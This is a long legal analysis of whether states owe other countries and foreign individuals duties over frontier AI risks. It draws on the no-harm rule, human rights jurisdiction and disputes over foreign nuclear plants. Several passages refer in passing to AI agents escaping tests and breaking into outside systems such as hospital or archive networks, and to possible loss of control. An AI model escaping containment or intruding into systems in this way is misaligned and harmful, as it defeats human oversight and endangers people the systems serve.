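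Norway could also drop the articles and rely on the Corfu Channel principle, which has no physical limit. Cyber Law Toolkit notes that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, agreed that cross-border harm from a cyber operation need not be physical. But *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) explains that it is disputed whether the principle creates a binding duty online. Finland and Japan regard the duty as law. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, and many governments have endorsed due diligence online only as a voluntary norm. An article on Just Security applies the duty to AI agents that a state allows companies to develop on its territory, including agents that malfunction, but says only that the duty "arguably" exists, which seems right.

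Foreseeability is less of a problem. The Commission asks what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot excuse itself by underestimating the danger. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has been foreseeable that an agent might escape from a test and break into outside systems. Marques, a Norway-based lawyer writing in 2026 about states' own cyber operations, similarly argues that a state that uses an AI system without adequate testing should answer for the predictable results, even if nobody can explain exactly why the system acted as it did. This argument applies to private laboratories only by analogy, because a government chooses its own operations but merely permits a company's.

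It is harder to say whether a catastrophic loss of control is foreseeable. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must regulate this risk even though experts disagree about it. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible damage. They quote an ambassador of Vanuatu who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." An international tribunal held in 2011 that a state fails to meet its duty of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and the ICJ adopted this test in its climate opinion, according to Völkerrechtsblog.

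Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities against their view. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general law, and at least one scholar holds that the principle applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues want developers to prove their products safe before selling them, but admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ refused to reverse the burden in Pulp Mills. The climate opinion also rested on a scientific consensus that does not exist for loss of control. Their case for a duty to investigate the risk is therefore much stronger than their case for a ban on unproven models.

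If an escaped AI system would endanger every state, the sensible conclusion is that the United States should notify them all. The United States might object that the articles protect a "State likely to be affected", and that nobody can say which state the system would harm. The Commission expected most cases to involve only a few countries, but it did not require a common border, and it suggested that information affecting many states could go through an international organisation.

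Causation would matter most after an accident. Norway would have to show that a particular model caused the damage, and that better American supervision would probably have prevented it. Logs might settle the first point, as they did for Medicare, though the developer would hold most of them. Nobody has yet settled it for the attempts on the Canadian archives. The second point would be even harder to prove if the model's weights had spread and several people had modified it. Norway could avoid most of this difficulty by complaining that the United States failed to assess a risk or give notice. Argentina made such a complaint without proving any damage, and Norway could do the same.

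### Who could bring a claim, and where

Article 42 of the Commission's separate articles on state responsibility allows an injured state to bring a claim (reprinted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission*, 2006). Norway would be an injured state if an American company's AI agent disabled Norwegian hospitals and the United States had failed in its duty of care.

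Article 48 helps states that have not yet suffered harm, because it lets any state object to the breach of a duty owed to the international community as a whole. That state can demand an end to the breach and guarantees against repetition, and can seek reparation for the victims, though not for itself. The ICJ has now held that the duty to prevent climate harm is one of these duties. It has not ruled on AI, but human extinction surely concerns every state if damage to the climate does.

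Even if a state has standing, the ICJ can decide its case only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has none in force. Canada, Albania and Uruguay had all consented in some form to the cases against them, and Ireland could take Britain to a tribunal over the MOX nuclear plant because both had joined the law of the sea convention. No treaty with a comparable clause on disputes clearly covers frontier AI. The ICJ also held in 1995, in a case about East Timor, that it needs consent however important the duty at issue. This barrier is more serious than any doubt about physical harm, because Norway could be right on every point of law and still have no court that could hear its case.

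Norway could also present its claim through diplomats, or take proportionate countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state may use to make another state comply. A small country would hesitate to take countermeasures against the United States. A more promising route is to ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Court, which does not require American or Chinese consent. Vanuatu led the campaign for the climate opinion. An opinion on AI would not be binding, and the Court might answer cautiously, but it could settle whether the no-harm rule applies to software.

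### The lesson of COVID-19

In 2020, lawyers and politicians argued over whether China owed other countries compensation for the pandemic. World Health Organization rules already required states to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, a much more specific duty than any that exists for AI. Critics accused China of reporting late and silencing doctors.

The no-harm rule was harder to apply. If the virus passed naturally from animals to people, it is unclear what hazardous activity China had carried out or permitted. If it escaped from a laboratory, the case against China is stronger, but nobody has proved that it did. A claimant would also have to show how many deaths an earlier warning would have prevented, which would be hard because many other governments also wasted time.

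No government took China to the ICJ. The state of Missouri sued it in an American court. Sovereign immunity, which generally protects countries from foreign courts, blocked nearly all of the case except a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim after China declined to take part. China does not recognise the judgment.

An AI case would be easier in some ways. No one would dispute that training a model is a human activity, and a developer's records might show what its agent had done. Governments may also have been reluctant to sue China because the next outbreak could start in their own country. Norway builds no frontier models, so it has less reason to fear a precedent about them. But consent, immunity and causation would still be obstacles. Governments mostly responded to the pandemic by negotiating new rules, including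 amended health regulations in 2024 and a pandemic agreement in 2025. States worried about AI would probably also do better to negotiate a duty to report incidents than to rely on a court to find one in the Trail Smelter case.

### Making someone pay

Individual victims may have better prospects than their governments. A Norwegian hospital could sue the developer in California, where American sovereign immunity would not protect a private company. Article 15 of the 2001 articles would forbid American courts to turn the hospital away because it was foreign or because the damage happened abroad. The hospital would still have to pay to sue a very rich company, and it might have to prove negligence from records the company held.

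In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for ways to make compensation easier. Under strict liability, the developer would pay even if it had been careful. Channelling, as in nuclear law, would direct every claim to one party, so a victim would not have to work out which company in a long supply chain was to blame. A pooled fund would spread the largest losses across the industry, perhaps with governments covering what it could not. Tran doubts that states engaged in an AI race will agree to any of this and deliberately proposes no scheme. She also asks why taxpayers should insure private AI companies. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines because vaccination benefits everyone, but the public benefit of a new model is less certain.

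The Commission's 2006 principles on compensation favour strict liability for the operator, but they have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so the physical limit applies to them too. Some writers would go further and hold the state itself liable without fault. Walton's *Duties Owed* develops such a theory for cyber attacks by states. States have accepted such liability by treaty for damage that their space objects cause on the ground, but no similar treaty exists for AI.

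Strict liability would also give a developer a reason to be careful, as long as it could pay for the harm. In the earlier example, the builder expected a net gain of 8 while other countries expected to lose 48. Full liability would add 48 to the builder's expected costs, so it would abandon the project. But if it could pay at most 100 units before going bankrupt, liability would add only 5 (0.05 × 100), and it would still go ahead. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the harm and what the builder could pay for an accident the size of an oil spill. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurers too, or leave nobody to compensate, only legal duties that apply beforehand would be useful.

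## Whether human rights duties protect people in other countries

Under the no-harm rule, states owe duties to other states, so a Kenyan who fears an American AI model depends on the Kenyan government to complain on her behalf. Human rights treaties give rights to individuals, and they can require a state to act before anyone dies. But a state generally owes these duties only to people within its jurisdiction, which in human rights law means a relationship between a state and a person, not a court's power to hear a case.

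People inside a country are within its jurisdiction. For people outside it, courts and UN committees ask what the state controls, and they disagree about which of these kinds of control count:

- Control over territory. Turkey had to answer for human rights in northern Cyprus because its troops controlled the area.
- Control over a person. If soldiers arrest someone abroad, that person is within their state's jurisdiction wherever they hold him.
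- Control over the source of the harm. A state that can regulate a factory near its border would owe duties to the people downwind, although it has no power over them.

The United States neither governs Nairobi nor holds the nurse prisoner, so only control over the source could help her.

### The case for protecting people abroad

In advisory opinion OC-23/17 of November 2017, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted control over the source of harm as a basis for jurisdiction. Colombia had asked about a state's duties beyond its borders under the American Convention on Human Rights (Papantoniou 2018). The Court answered that when environmental damage crosses a border, its victims are within the jurisdiction of the state where it began, as long as something that state did or failed to do caused the violation of their rights. That state controls the activity and is in a position to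 prevent the harm. According to Verfassungsblog, no international human rights tribunal had based jurisdiction on this kind of control before. The Court also called such jurisdiction "exceptional" and said that judges must decide case by case, according to the American Society of International Law's note *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*. Like the ICJ's climate opinion, OC-23/17 carries authority but is not binding.

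The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 experts, oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under its *General comment No. 36* (2019), whether a state has right-to-life duties to a person depends on whether it controls that person's enjoyment of the right. The usual test had been whether the state controls the person, as Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) points out. The new test covers people abroad if a state's activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner".

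This guidance suits a claim about AI well. It covers private companies, including what they do abroad, so the United States could still owe duties if an American company trained its model in the United Arab Emirates. A state may breach its duty even if nobody dies, but it only has to take reasonable measures that do not burden it disproportionately. The committee goes further on the environment, telling states to consult other countries about activities likely to do significant damage, but it does not extend this advice to new technology.

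General comments are not binding, though the ICJ said in 2010 that it gives great weight to the committee's interpretations. The committee later applied its test to a 2013 Mediterranean shipwreck in which more than 200 people drowned. The boat was in Malta's rescue zone, but its passengers had phoned Italy first, and an Italian navy ship was about an hour away. The committee found that the passengers were within Italy's jurisdiction because Italian decisions affected them directly and foreseeably. Italian officials knew about that particular boat, so the passengers' connection with Italy was much stronger than the nurse's connection with California.

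In 2017 the committee rejected a complaint by Palestinian villagers that Canada had failed to control Canadian companies that were building homes for Israeli settlers. The committee accepted that a state may have to stop its companies from violating rights abroad, but it found the link to Canada too weak.

The best precedent for the nurse is the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol to the Convention* (2021), usually called *Sacchi v. Argentina*. Sixteen children from 12 countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained that Argentina was doing too little about climate change. The committee adopted the Inter-American Court's test and applied it in these steps:

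1. Argentina controlled the source of the harm, because it could regulate emissions on its territory and enforce the rules.
2. Those emissions contributed to the harm, and other countries' emissions did not excuse Argentina.
3. Argentina could reasonably have foreseen the harm. It had known about climate change for decades and had signed the UN climate convention in 1992.
4. The harm to the children was significant.

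The children who lived abroad passed the test, including a Nigerian girl with asthma who had regularly been hospitalised because of polluted air. The committee still rejected their complaint because none of them had tried the Argentine courts first. Its decisions are not binding, so *Sacchi* is useful mainly for its reasoning.

In 2025 the Inter-American Court repeated its test in another advisory opinion. The court asks every member of the Organization of American States (OAS) to take the opinion into account, according to its official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025). That includes the United States, as Blackstone Chambers points out, but a state can take an opinion into account without obeying it. According to ELAW's *Emergencia climática y derechos humanos, Opinión consultiva AO 32/25* (2026), the opinion also covers states that only contributed to the damage, and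 requires prompt redress for victims abroad.

The Court's strongest holding was that international law absolutely prohibits massive and irreversible damage to the environment, because nobody can enjoy any right on an uninhabitable planet. A lawyer could make the same argument against an AI system that might kill everyone. But the Court limited this prohibition to the environment, and it relied on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

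### The European and American objections

In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people in Portugal sued their own country and 32 others over climate change. The European Court of Human Rights (2024) rejected the case in April. It accepted that a state has ultimate control over the activities on its territory that produce emissions, that these emissions harm people who have no say in its democratic process, and that the problem is "truly existential". But it held that the applicants were within the jurisdiction of Portugal alone.

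Their main reason was that a state has jurisdiction over someone abroad only if it controls the person, not just the person's interests. Otherwise almost anyone on Earth could bring a climate claim against any European state, and the European Convention on Human Rights would become a global climate treaty. This reason applies just as strongly to AI. If control over interests were enough, an American model that endangered everyone would put eight billion people within American jurisdiction.

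Another of the Court's reasons is weaker for AI. Greenhouse gases come from housing, transport, farming and other basic activities, and the Court noted that nobody can trace them to a few dangerous installations. A handful of companies make frontier models, and a government can find their data centres. The Court also pointed out that states can raise one another's climate duties through an extensive UN process, and AI has no process as old or as detailed. These differences would help a judge who wanted to treat AI as a special case, but they don't give the state control over the nurse.

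The Court also considered the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities. It said they place the activity in one state's jurisdiction and its effects in another's, which makes them a poor basis for an individual's claim. It declined to follow the Inter-American Court and the child rights committee, which in its view use a different notion of jurisdiction.

The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States or China. *Duarte Agostinho* would be directly relevant if Google DeepMind trained a dangerous model in London or Mistral trained one in France, and the nurse would then probably lose a claim. American or Chinese lawyers could still borrow its reasoning in their own courts.

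The United States has an older objection based on the text of the Covenant. Article 2 protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". American officials told the UN committee in 1995 that a person must meet both conditions, and that the Covenant therefore does not protect anyone outside the United States. They relied partly on the drafting history, in which Eleanor Roosevelt's delegation proposed the words about territory in 1950.

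The UN committee disagrees with the American position. In 1981, in a case about Uruguayan agents who had kidnapped a man in Argentina, it said it would be "unconscionable" to let a state commit violations abroad that it could not commit at home. The ICJ also held in 2004 that the Covenant can apply outside a state's territory. In 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote a memo rejecting the American position, but the government reaffirmed it in 2014. Even Koh's memo would not help the nurse much. He thought a state must not itself violate the rights of people it controls abroad, but he treated the duty to protect people from others, such as private companies, as largely territorial.

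### What a resident of Kenya could do

The table shows the main treaties and declarations and what each offers the nurse.

| Instrument | United States | China | What it offers the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Ratified in 1992 | Signed in 1998, never ratified | No complaint against either; the committee reviews the United States |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed, never ratified | Ratified in 1992 | No complaint against either, even for her children; the committee reviews China |
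| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Signed, never ratified | Ratified in 2001 | No complaint against either; a committee reviews China |
| American Convention on Human Rights | Signed, never ratified | Not eligible | No case before the Inter-American Court |
| American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man | Applies to OAS members | Does not apply | A petition against the United States |

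If the company trains its model in California, the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the obvious treaty to use, but the United States has not accepted the protocol that lets individuals complain to its committee. American judges would not apply the Covenant directly either, because the Senate declared in 1992 that its main provisions cannot be enforced in court without further legislation.

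Another government could complain instead, but only if it has accepted the procedure for complaints between states, as the United States has. Norway has accepted it, but Kenya has not. If Norway complained, the committee could offer to mediate and write a report, but it could not order the United States to do anything.

The nurse could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which hears complaints against the United States under the American Declaration. She would normally have to try the US courts first. The Commission could then recommend that the United States require safety tests, or ask it to take urgent measures, but the US government regards the Commission's recommendations as non-binding. In 2006 the Commission declined to process a petition from Inuit who blamed US emissions for damage to their Arctic homes. That was before the Inter-American Court's opinions of 2017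 and 2025, so a new petition would have a better chance.

A person harmed in another country would have even fewer options if the AI model were in China. China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so it should not defeat the treaty's purpose, but that obligation is much weaker than a duty to supervise AI companies. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macau, where it took effect under British and Portuguese rule.

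In principle, a Kenyan child has a stronger claim against China than the nurse does. China has ratified the child rights convention, and its government can regulate its AI laboratories, so it would meet the test of control in *Sacchi*. But China has not accepted the complaints procedure that the children used against Argentina, and no regional human rights court has jurisdiction over it.

The nurse could most easily bring a claim against her own government. Nobody in *Duarte Agostinho* disputed that the applicants were within Portugal's jurisdiction, and the nurse is within Kenya's. Kenya has ratified the Covenant, so by the UN committee's standard it must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to her life, including threats from foreign companies operating in Kenya. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which also binds Kenya, protects life in Article 4. A Kenyan court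 could order the government to secure hospital networks, for example, but it could not order an inspection in California.

Kenya's duty to protect its people gives it a good reason to ask for information. Its government cannot protect them from a dangerous model it has never heard of, so it could tell the United States or China that it needs incident reports to meet its own legal obligations. Neither country would have to agree. But the request would not depend on either of them owing human rights duties to people in Kenya, so the dispute over jurisdiction would not be a reason to refuse it.

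Kenyan courts may also hear claims against the companies themselves. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi accepted jurisdiction over Meta in a case about Facebook posts that allegedly fuelled killings in Ethiopia. But a developer with no staff or assets in Kenya might ignore a judgment.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

Even if a tribunal agreed that control over the source is enough, the nurse would still have to show that the United States could reasonably have foreseen a threat to her life. This is the hardest step, because the evidence is much weaker than in *Sacchi*, where Argentina did not dispute that it had known about climate change for decades.

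A tribunal would probably look at each danger separately. The break-ins of 2026 made an intrusion into a foreign hospital's network foreseeable, and one could reasonably go further and infer that an agent might disable equipment there and kill a patient. An engineered pandemic is also foreseeable to some degree, but the model's effect would be less direct if a criminal used it to make the pathogen. The most extreme danger, a system that nobody can stop, could kill the nurse very directly. But the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, so foreseeability is hardest to prove for the danger that would harm the most people.

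The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asks what a state could have foreseen when it acted or failed to act, so the nurse could not rely on evidence that appeared later. Each published incident would strengthen claims about what states did afterwards, because it would make similar harm easier to foresee.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows whom an escaped model would harm. *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The European Court asked whether the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person. The nurse could not meet that standard. The UN committee's test does not expressly require an identified victim, but in its shipwreck case, officials knew the people were in danger.

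A state only has to take proportionate measures, so the nurse would do better to ask for something modest than for a ban on training. A tribunal could hardly object to a rule requiring companies to test their agents in properly sealed systems and promptly warn anyone abroad whom an agent may have endangered. The break-ins alone are probably enough evidence to justify it.

### Using the argument without a court

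The UN Human Rights Committee regularly questions the countries that have ratified the Covenant. Kenyan campaigners could ask it to find out what American law requires before a company tests an agent that can hack, and who must warn a hospital in Nairobi if the agent gets out. The committee could publish criticisms and recommendations even though the United States denies having any duties to Kenyans under the Covenant. But it last reviewed the United States in October 2023, and it reviews each country only about once every eight years, which is far too slow for an industry that releases several new models a year.

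The dispute over American surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks is the most encouraging precedent. In January 2014, President Obama ordered intelligence agencies to extend some privacy protections to foreigners. Two months later, the UN Human Rights Committee told the United States to respect privacy regardless of nationality or location. The United States never accepted that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights required this, so a government can protect people abroad without accepting a legal duty to do so. However, the pressure came mostly from angry allies and the press, and Obama acted before the committee made its recommendation.

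China's reviews by the committees on children's rights and on economic and social rights offer similar opportunities. In *Sacchi*, Argentina suggested that a state review or a general comment would suit the children's concerns better than a complaint. The children's rights committee published a general comment on the environment and climate change in 2023. A similar comment on AI could address China's duties to children abroad, but it would not bind China. The United States has not ratified the children's rights convention.

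Any government can also raise the subject in the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members question one another about human rights. Kenya could put the same questions to both leading states there, whatever treaties they have ratified. The United States did not attend its own review in November 2025, so Kenya might not get an answer from it.

UN bodies have already applied human rights law to AI in general terms. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by the United States, which says that states must respect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It does not settle whether the United States owes this duty to people in other countries. General Comment 36, from the UN Human Rights Committee, is more specific about autonomous weapons. It says that states should not develop them or put them into operation unless someone has established that their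 use would respect the right to life. Exposed states want roughly the same proof before frontier models are deployed. This passage does not cover most frontier models, because they are commercial products, but Kenya or Norway could ask the committee to apply the same condition to any model that its developer has rated as dangerous in its own tests.

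## What neighbours of foreign nuclear plants have obtained

Disputes over foreign nuclear plants are the best guide to what exposed states might get from the countries that build frontier AI. A serious reactor accident is unlikely, but it could do great damage in a neighbouring country, whose people have no vote on whether the reactor runs. Governments have argued over such plants for half a century, which is long enough to see what the neighbours' demands achieved.

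### The treaties that made information a duty

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The radiation came from Chernobyl, more than 1,000 km away in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government admitted the accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it.

Five months later, governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send a dangerous amount of radioactive material across a border, the state of origin must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it must then send the data those countries need to protect people. More than 120 states have joined, including the United States and China. But nobody inspects them, and both leading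 states have opted out of binding dispute settlement. The convention does not cover near misses, so a state need not report a failed cooling pump if no radiation is likely to cross the border.

The Espoo Convention of 1991 applies earlier, while a project is still on paper. It works like this:

1. The state of origin notifies any country that a listed project, such as a nuclear reactor, is likely to harm significantly. It must do this no later than it tells its own public.
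2. The other country decides whether to take part.
3. It receives the environmental impact assessment, and its people can comment on the same terms as people in the state of origin.
4. The two governments discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the harm.
5. The state of origin decides, taking the comments into account, and sends the other country its decision and reasons.

About 45 parties have joined the convention, nearly all in Europe and Central Asia. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China has done neither, so it does not bind either leading state.

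A government that thinks another has broken the Espoo Convention can complain to the convention's Implementation Committee, which can also open a case after a tip from a campaign group. The committee reports to a meeting of all the parties, which can declare a breach but cannot fine anyone. The committee can keep asking questions for years, though. In its follow-up on a Belarusian plant, it received annual reports from both Belarus and Lithuania, and each government commented on the other's.

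The parties sometimes overrule their own committee. In 2014 the committee found that Ukraine had extended the life of two old reactors at Rivne without considering the neighbours, but the parties refused to endorse the finding, according to Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups. Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) reports a similar finding against France. That finding still needs the parties' confirmation at a meeting planned for December 2026.

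The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 binds the United States and China. Each member must license its civil nuclear power plants, inspect them and be able to suspend or revoke a licence. It must also consult countries near a proposed plant if the plant is likely to affect them, and give them the information they need to judge the danger for themselves. Every three years, each member reports on its own compliance, other members send written questions, and they all meet to discuss the answers. The reviewers do not inspect reactors. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British regulator, wrote *The United Kingdom's Eighth National Report* (2019) with contributions from the companies that run or build British plants. A bad review carries no penalty, but a regulator may prefer fixing a problem to explaining it to dozens of foreign experts.

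### Austria and Temelín

The Czech plant at Temelín is 50 km from Austria, whose voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. When the first reactor was about to start in 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. In December the two governments signed a protocol in Melk, Austria. The Czechs promised to involve Austria in safety reviews and an environmental assessment, and Austria agreed to prevent further blockades, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Attempt to control Temelin rejected*.

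Experts from the two countries and the European Commission then worked through 29 Austrian concerns. The Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) counted nine as closed, left ten to regular talks between the two countries and sent ten for further review. One of those sent for review was Austria's fear that a steam valve could stick open if water came through with the steam, which could lead to a severe accident. The Czechs replied that similar valves had passed tests in France, and refused to add the extra isolation valves that Austria wanted. An EU expert group separately recommended that the Czechs finish proving that the valves worked.

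It also wanted protection against high-pressure pipes that might break and lash about. Czech regulators planned to certify the pipes as not liable to break, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Temelin control attempt rejected*. So Austria's pressure may have led to more evidence about the plant than it did to new equipment, and the EU's reviewers deserve part of the credit. The final agreement of November 2001 also included a hotline and an early-warning system, according to FAOLEX's *Agreement between Austria and the Czech Republic*. Czech and Austrian officials still meet every year, according to the *List of Bilateral Cooperation with Neighbouring Countries* from SÚJB, the Czech nuclear regulator.

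The Melk environmental impact assessment called the Temelin nuclear plant's impact "negligible and acceptable". Greenpeace rejected the assessment, according to Radio Prague's *Greenpeace rejects Melk environmental impact assessment on Temelin*.

Austria had unusual leverage at the time, because the Czech Republic wanted to join the EU and every member had to approve. Austria's far-right Freedom Party campaigned to make closing Temelín a condition of entry. The Austrian government made the smaller request that the EU's court be able to enforce the Melk commitments, but got only a joint declaration that both countries would honour them, according to Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration*.

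In 2001 the province of Upper Austria, which owned farmland about 60 km from the Temelín nuclear plant, sued ČEZ, the Czech company that runs it, in the Austrian city of Linz. Austrian law lets a landowner stop harmful emissions from a neighbour's land, but the landowner can claim only compensation if the authorities have approved the neighbour's installation. Austria's supreme court had decided that only Austrian approvals counted, which left Temelín open to an order to shut down. The European Court of Justice held in *Land Oberösterreich v ČEZ as* (2009) that this rule discriminated against a plant with valid Czech permits.

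The Temelin ruling depends on a ban on discrimination inside the EU, where members share rules on radiation. World Nuclear News' *Austrian courts cannot shut Temelin* reported it more broadly, as a finding that courts have no authority over another member state. Norway and the United States have no such ban or shared rules between them, so a Norwegian court might be freer to issue an order against an American AI developer, but it would struggle to enforce the order in California.

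Temelín has run at full capacity since 2003. The Czech and Austrian governments never agreed about nuclear energy, but the Czech government's *Parliamentary Commission Temelin declares its mission completed* (2008) records their agreement that each country may choose its own energy policy and that its neighbours have a legitimate interest in the safety of its plants. An exposed state could reasonably ask Washington to accept both principles for AI.

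### Ireland and Sellafield

In October 2001 Britain approved a plant at Sellafield, across the sea from Ireland, to make mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from reprocessed material. Ireland began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. While the arbitrators were being chosen, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to order Britain to suspend the approval and guarantee that no radioactive shipments would take place, according to *The Mox Plant Case* (2003).

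The tribunal saw no urgent need for a suspension because Britain had promised that the plant would cause no extra sea shipments before the following summer. But ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) required the two countries to exchange information about the risks, monitor the effects on the Irish Sea and work out measures against pollution where appropriate. The order came 24 days after Ireland's request, which is less time than OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in after discovering it. An international tribunal can therefore act fast enough to be useful if both states have accepted its authority in advance.

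Ireland did worse in later rulings. In a separate arbitration, it asked for passages on the plant's economics that Britain had cut from published reports. The arbitrators refused the request in 2003 because the passages were not information about the state of the sea. AI developers could make a similar argument about commercial secrets, so a treaty on disclosure would need to list what they must disclose. In 2006 the European Court of Justice held that Ireland should not have taken its main dispute outside the EU's own courts, and Ireland dropped the case. Britain did later give Irish officials access to the site and to monitoring data. The plant closed in 2011, but only because it had lost its Japanese customers after the Fukushima disaster.

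### Lithuania and Astravets

Belarus built its first nuclear power station at Astravets (also spelled Ostrovets), about 50 km from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Lithuania took part in the environmental assessment from 2008, but said Belarus had not answered its questions. It complained to the Espoo committee in June 2011, according to 15min's *Espoo committee*.

The parties to the Espoo Convention found Belarus in breach in June 2014, when construction was already under way. *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention* (Mitev, 2014) reports that they asked Belarus to cooperate with Lithuania and seek an independent IAEA assessment. In February 2019 they found another breach over the choice of site. The Belarusian documents mentioned alternatives but did not give enough information to "justify the choice of the Astravets site", according to the text quoted in Charter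 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*. Belarus accused its critics of political manipulation, and BelTA's *Belarus urges to prevent political manipulation of Espoo Convention instruments* presents its position.

Belarus started the plant's first reactor in 2020 and the second in 2023. That December, the parties to the Espoo Convention again decided that Belarus was in breach, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). Lithuania has won repeated rulings, but the plant is operating at the site Belarus chose.

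Lithuania also refused to let the plant's electricity into its market. Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019) reports that Lithuania took the 2019 ruling as support for this refusal. The ban did not stop the plant. Belarus did accept some outside scrutiny of the plant's safety. The Council of the EU (2013) noted that Belarus had agreed to use the EU's stress-test method, which checks how reactors would cope with extreme natural events. European regulators reviewed the results in 2018 and recommended improvements.

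### Hinkley Point C

Britain did not notify its neighbours before approving Hinkley Point C, a large plant in Somerset, because it considered serious harm abroad very unlikely. Campaigners in Ireland and a German member of parliament complained. Energy Voice, which put the site 150 miles from the Irish coast, reported that the Espoo committee found a "profound suspicion of non-compliance".

A UN committee asked Britain to talk to any country that "cannot exclude" a significant impact from Hinkley Point, as An Phoblacht (2016) reports. This wording helps exposed states because they don't have to prove that harm is likely. The committee later suggested that Britain consider holding off further work on the site, according to the Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*.

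But when the parties met in Minsk in June 2017, they postponed their decisions on Hinkley, Astravets and the Ukrainian reactors. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) called the outcome unprecedented. A month later the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany, denying any breach but inviting comments on Hinkley's impact. Germany thus got a form of consultation years after Britain had approved the project.

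A committee under the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to environmental information, also examined whether Germans had been given a fair chance to take part. The Irish government merely noted the committee's findings in parliament and said Ireland was not a party to the case (Oireachtas, 2017). Governments that trade heavily with a neighbour may prefer to leave complaints to campaigners.

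Austria challenged the project's subsidy in the EU courts. The European Commission had allowed Britain to guarantee the plant's electricity price for 35 years, and Austria argued that subsidising nuclear power did not serve any common interest. Construction continued during the case, which Austria lost in 2018 and again on appeal in 2020, partly because EU members may choose their own energy sources.

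### Barsebäck and the Pacific tests

The Barsebäck nuclear plant in southern Sweden is 20 km from Copenhagen. According to Environment Daily, Denmark campaigned for its closure from 1987, through diplomacy rather than the courts. In 1988 Sweden decided to close one of the plant's two reactors in 1995. Sweden's energy minister called the decision "irrevocable", according to a history of the period by Vattenfall, a Swedish energy company. The reactor was still running in 1999.

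The two reactors shut in 1999 and 2005, after the operator had challenged the closure and negotiated for replacement generating capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*. Danish pressure had some effect, as Nuclear Engineering International reports that Sweden's industry minister promised to close the second reactor after meeting his Danish counterpart. But Swedes had voted in 1980 to phase out all their reactors, so Denmark probably influenced the order of closure more than the phase-out itself. The association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden* reports that Sweden repealed the phase-out in 2010 and now plans new reactors.

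The oldest of these disputes was over nuclear weapons tests rather than power stations. France was testing bombs in the air over Polynesia, and fallout reached Australia and New Zealand, thousands of kilometres away. In 1973 the two countries asked the International Court of Justice to declare the tests unlawful. The Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on them while the case continued. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and went on testing.

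In 1974 French leaders announced that France would stop its tests in the air. The Court held that these public statements legally bound France, so it had nothing left to decide. France moved its tests underground, which its engineers were by then ready to do. When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case but failed because the original dispute was about tests in the air. France stopped testing for good in 1996 after worldwide protests.

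### How often neighbours got what they asked for

| Dispute | Main demand | Legal basis and forum | Result | Change at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Temelín | Safety improvements and a say in reviews | Melk agreement; talks with EU help | Expert reviews, hotline, yearly meetings | More proof that valves and pipes were safe |
| Upper Austria, Temelín | Stop the radiation risk | Austrian property law; Linz court and the EU's court | Lost in 2009 | None |
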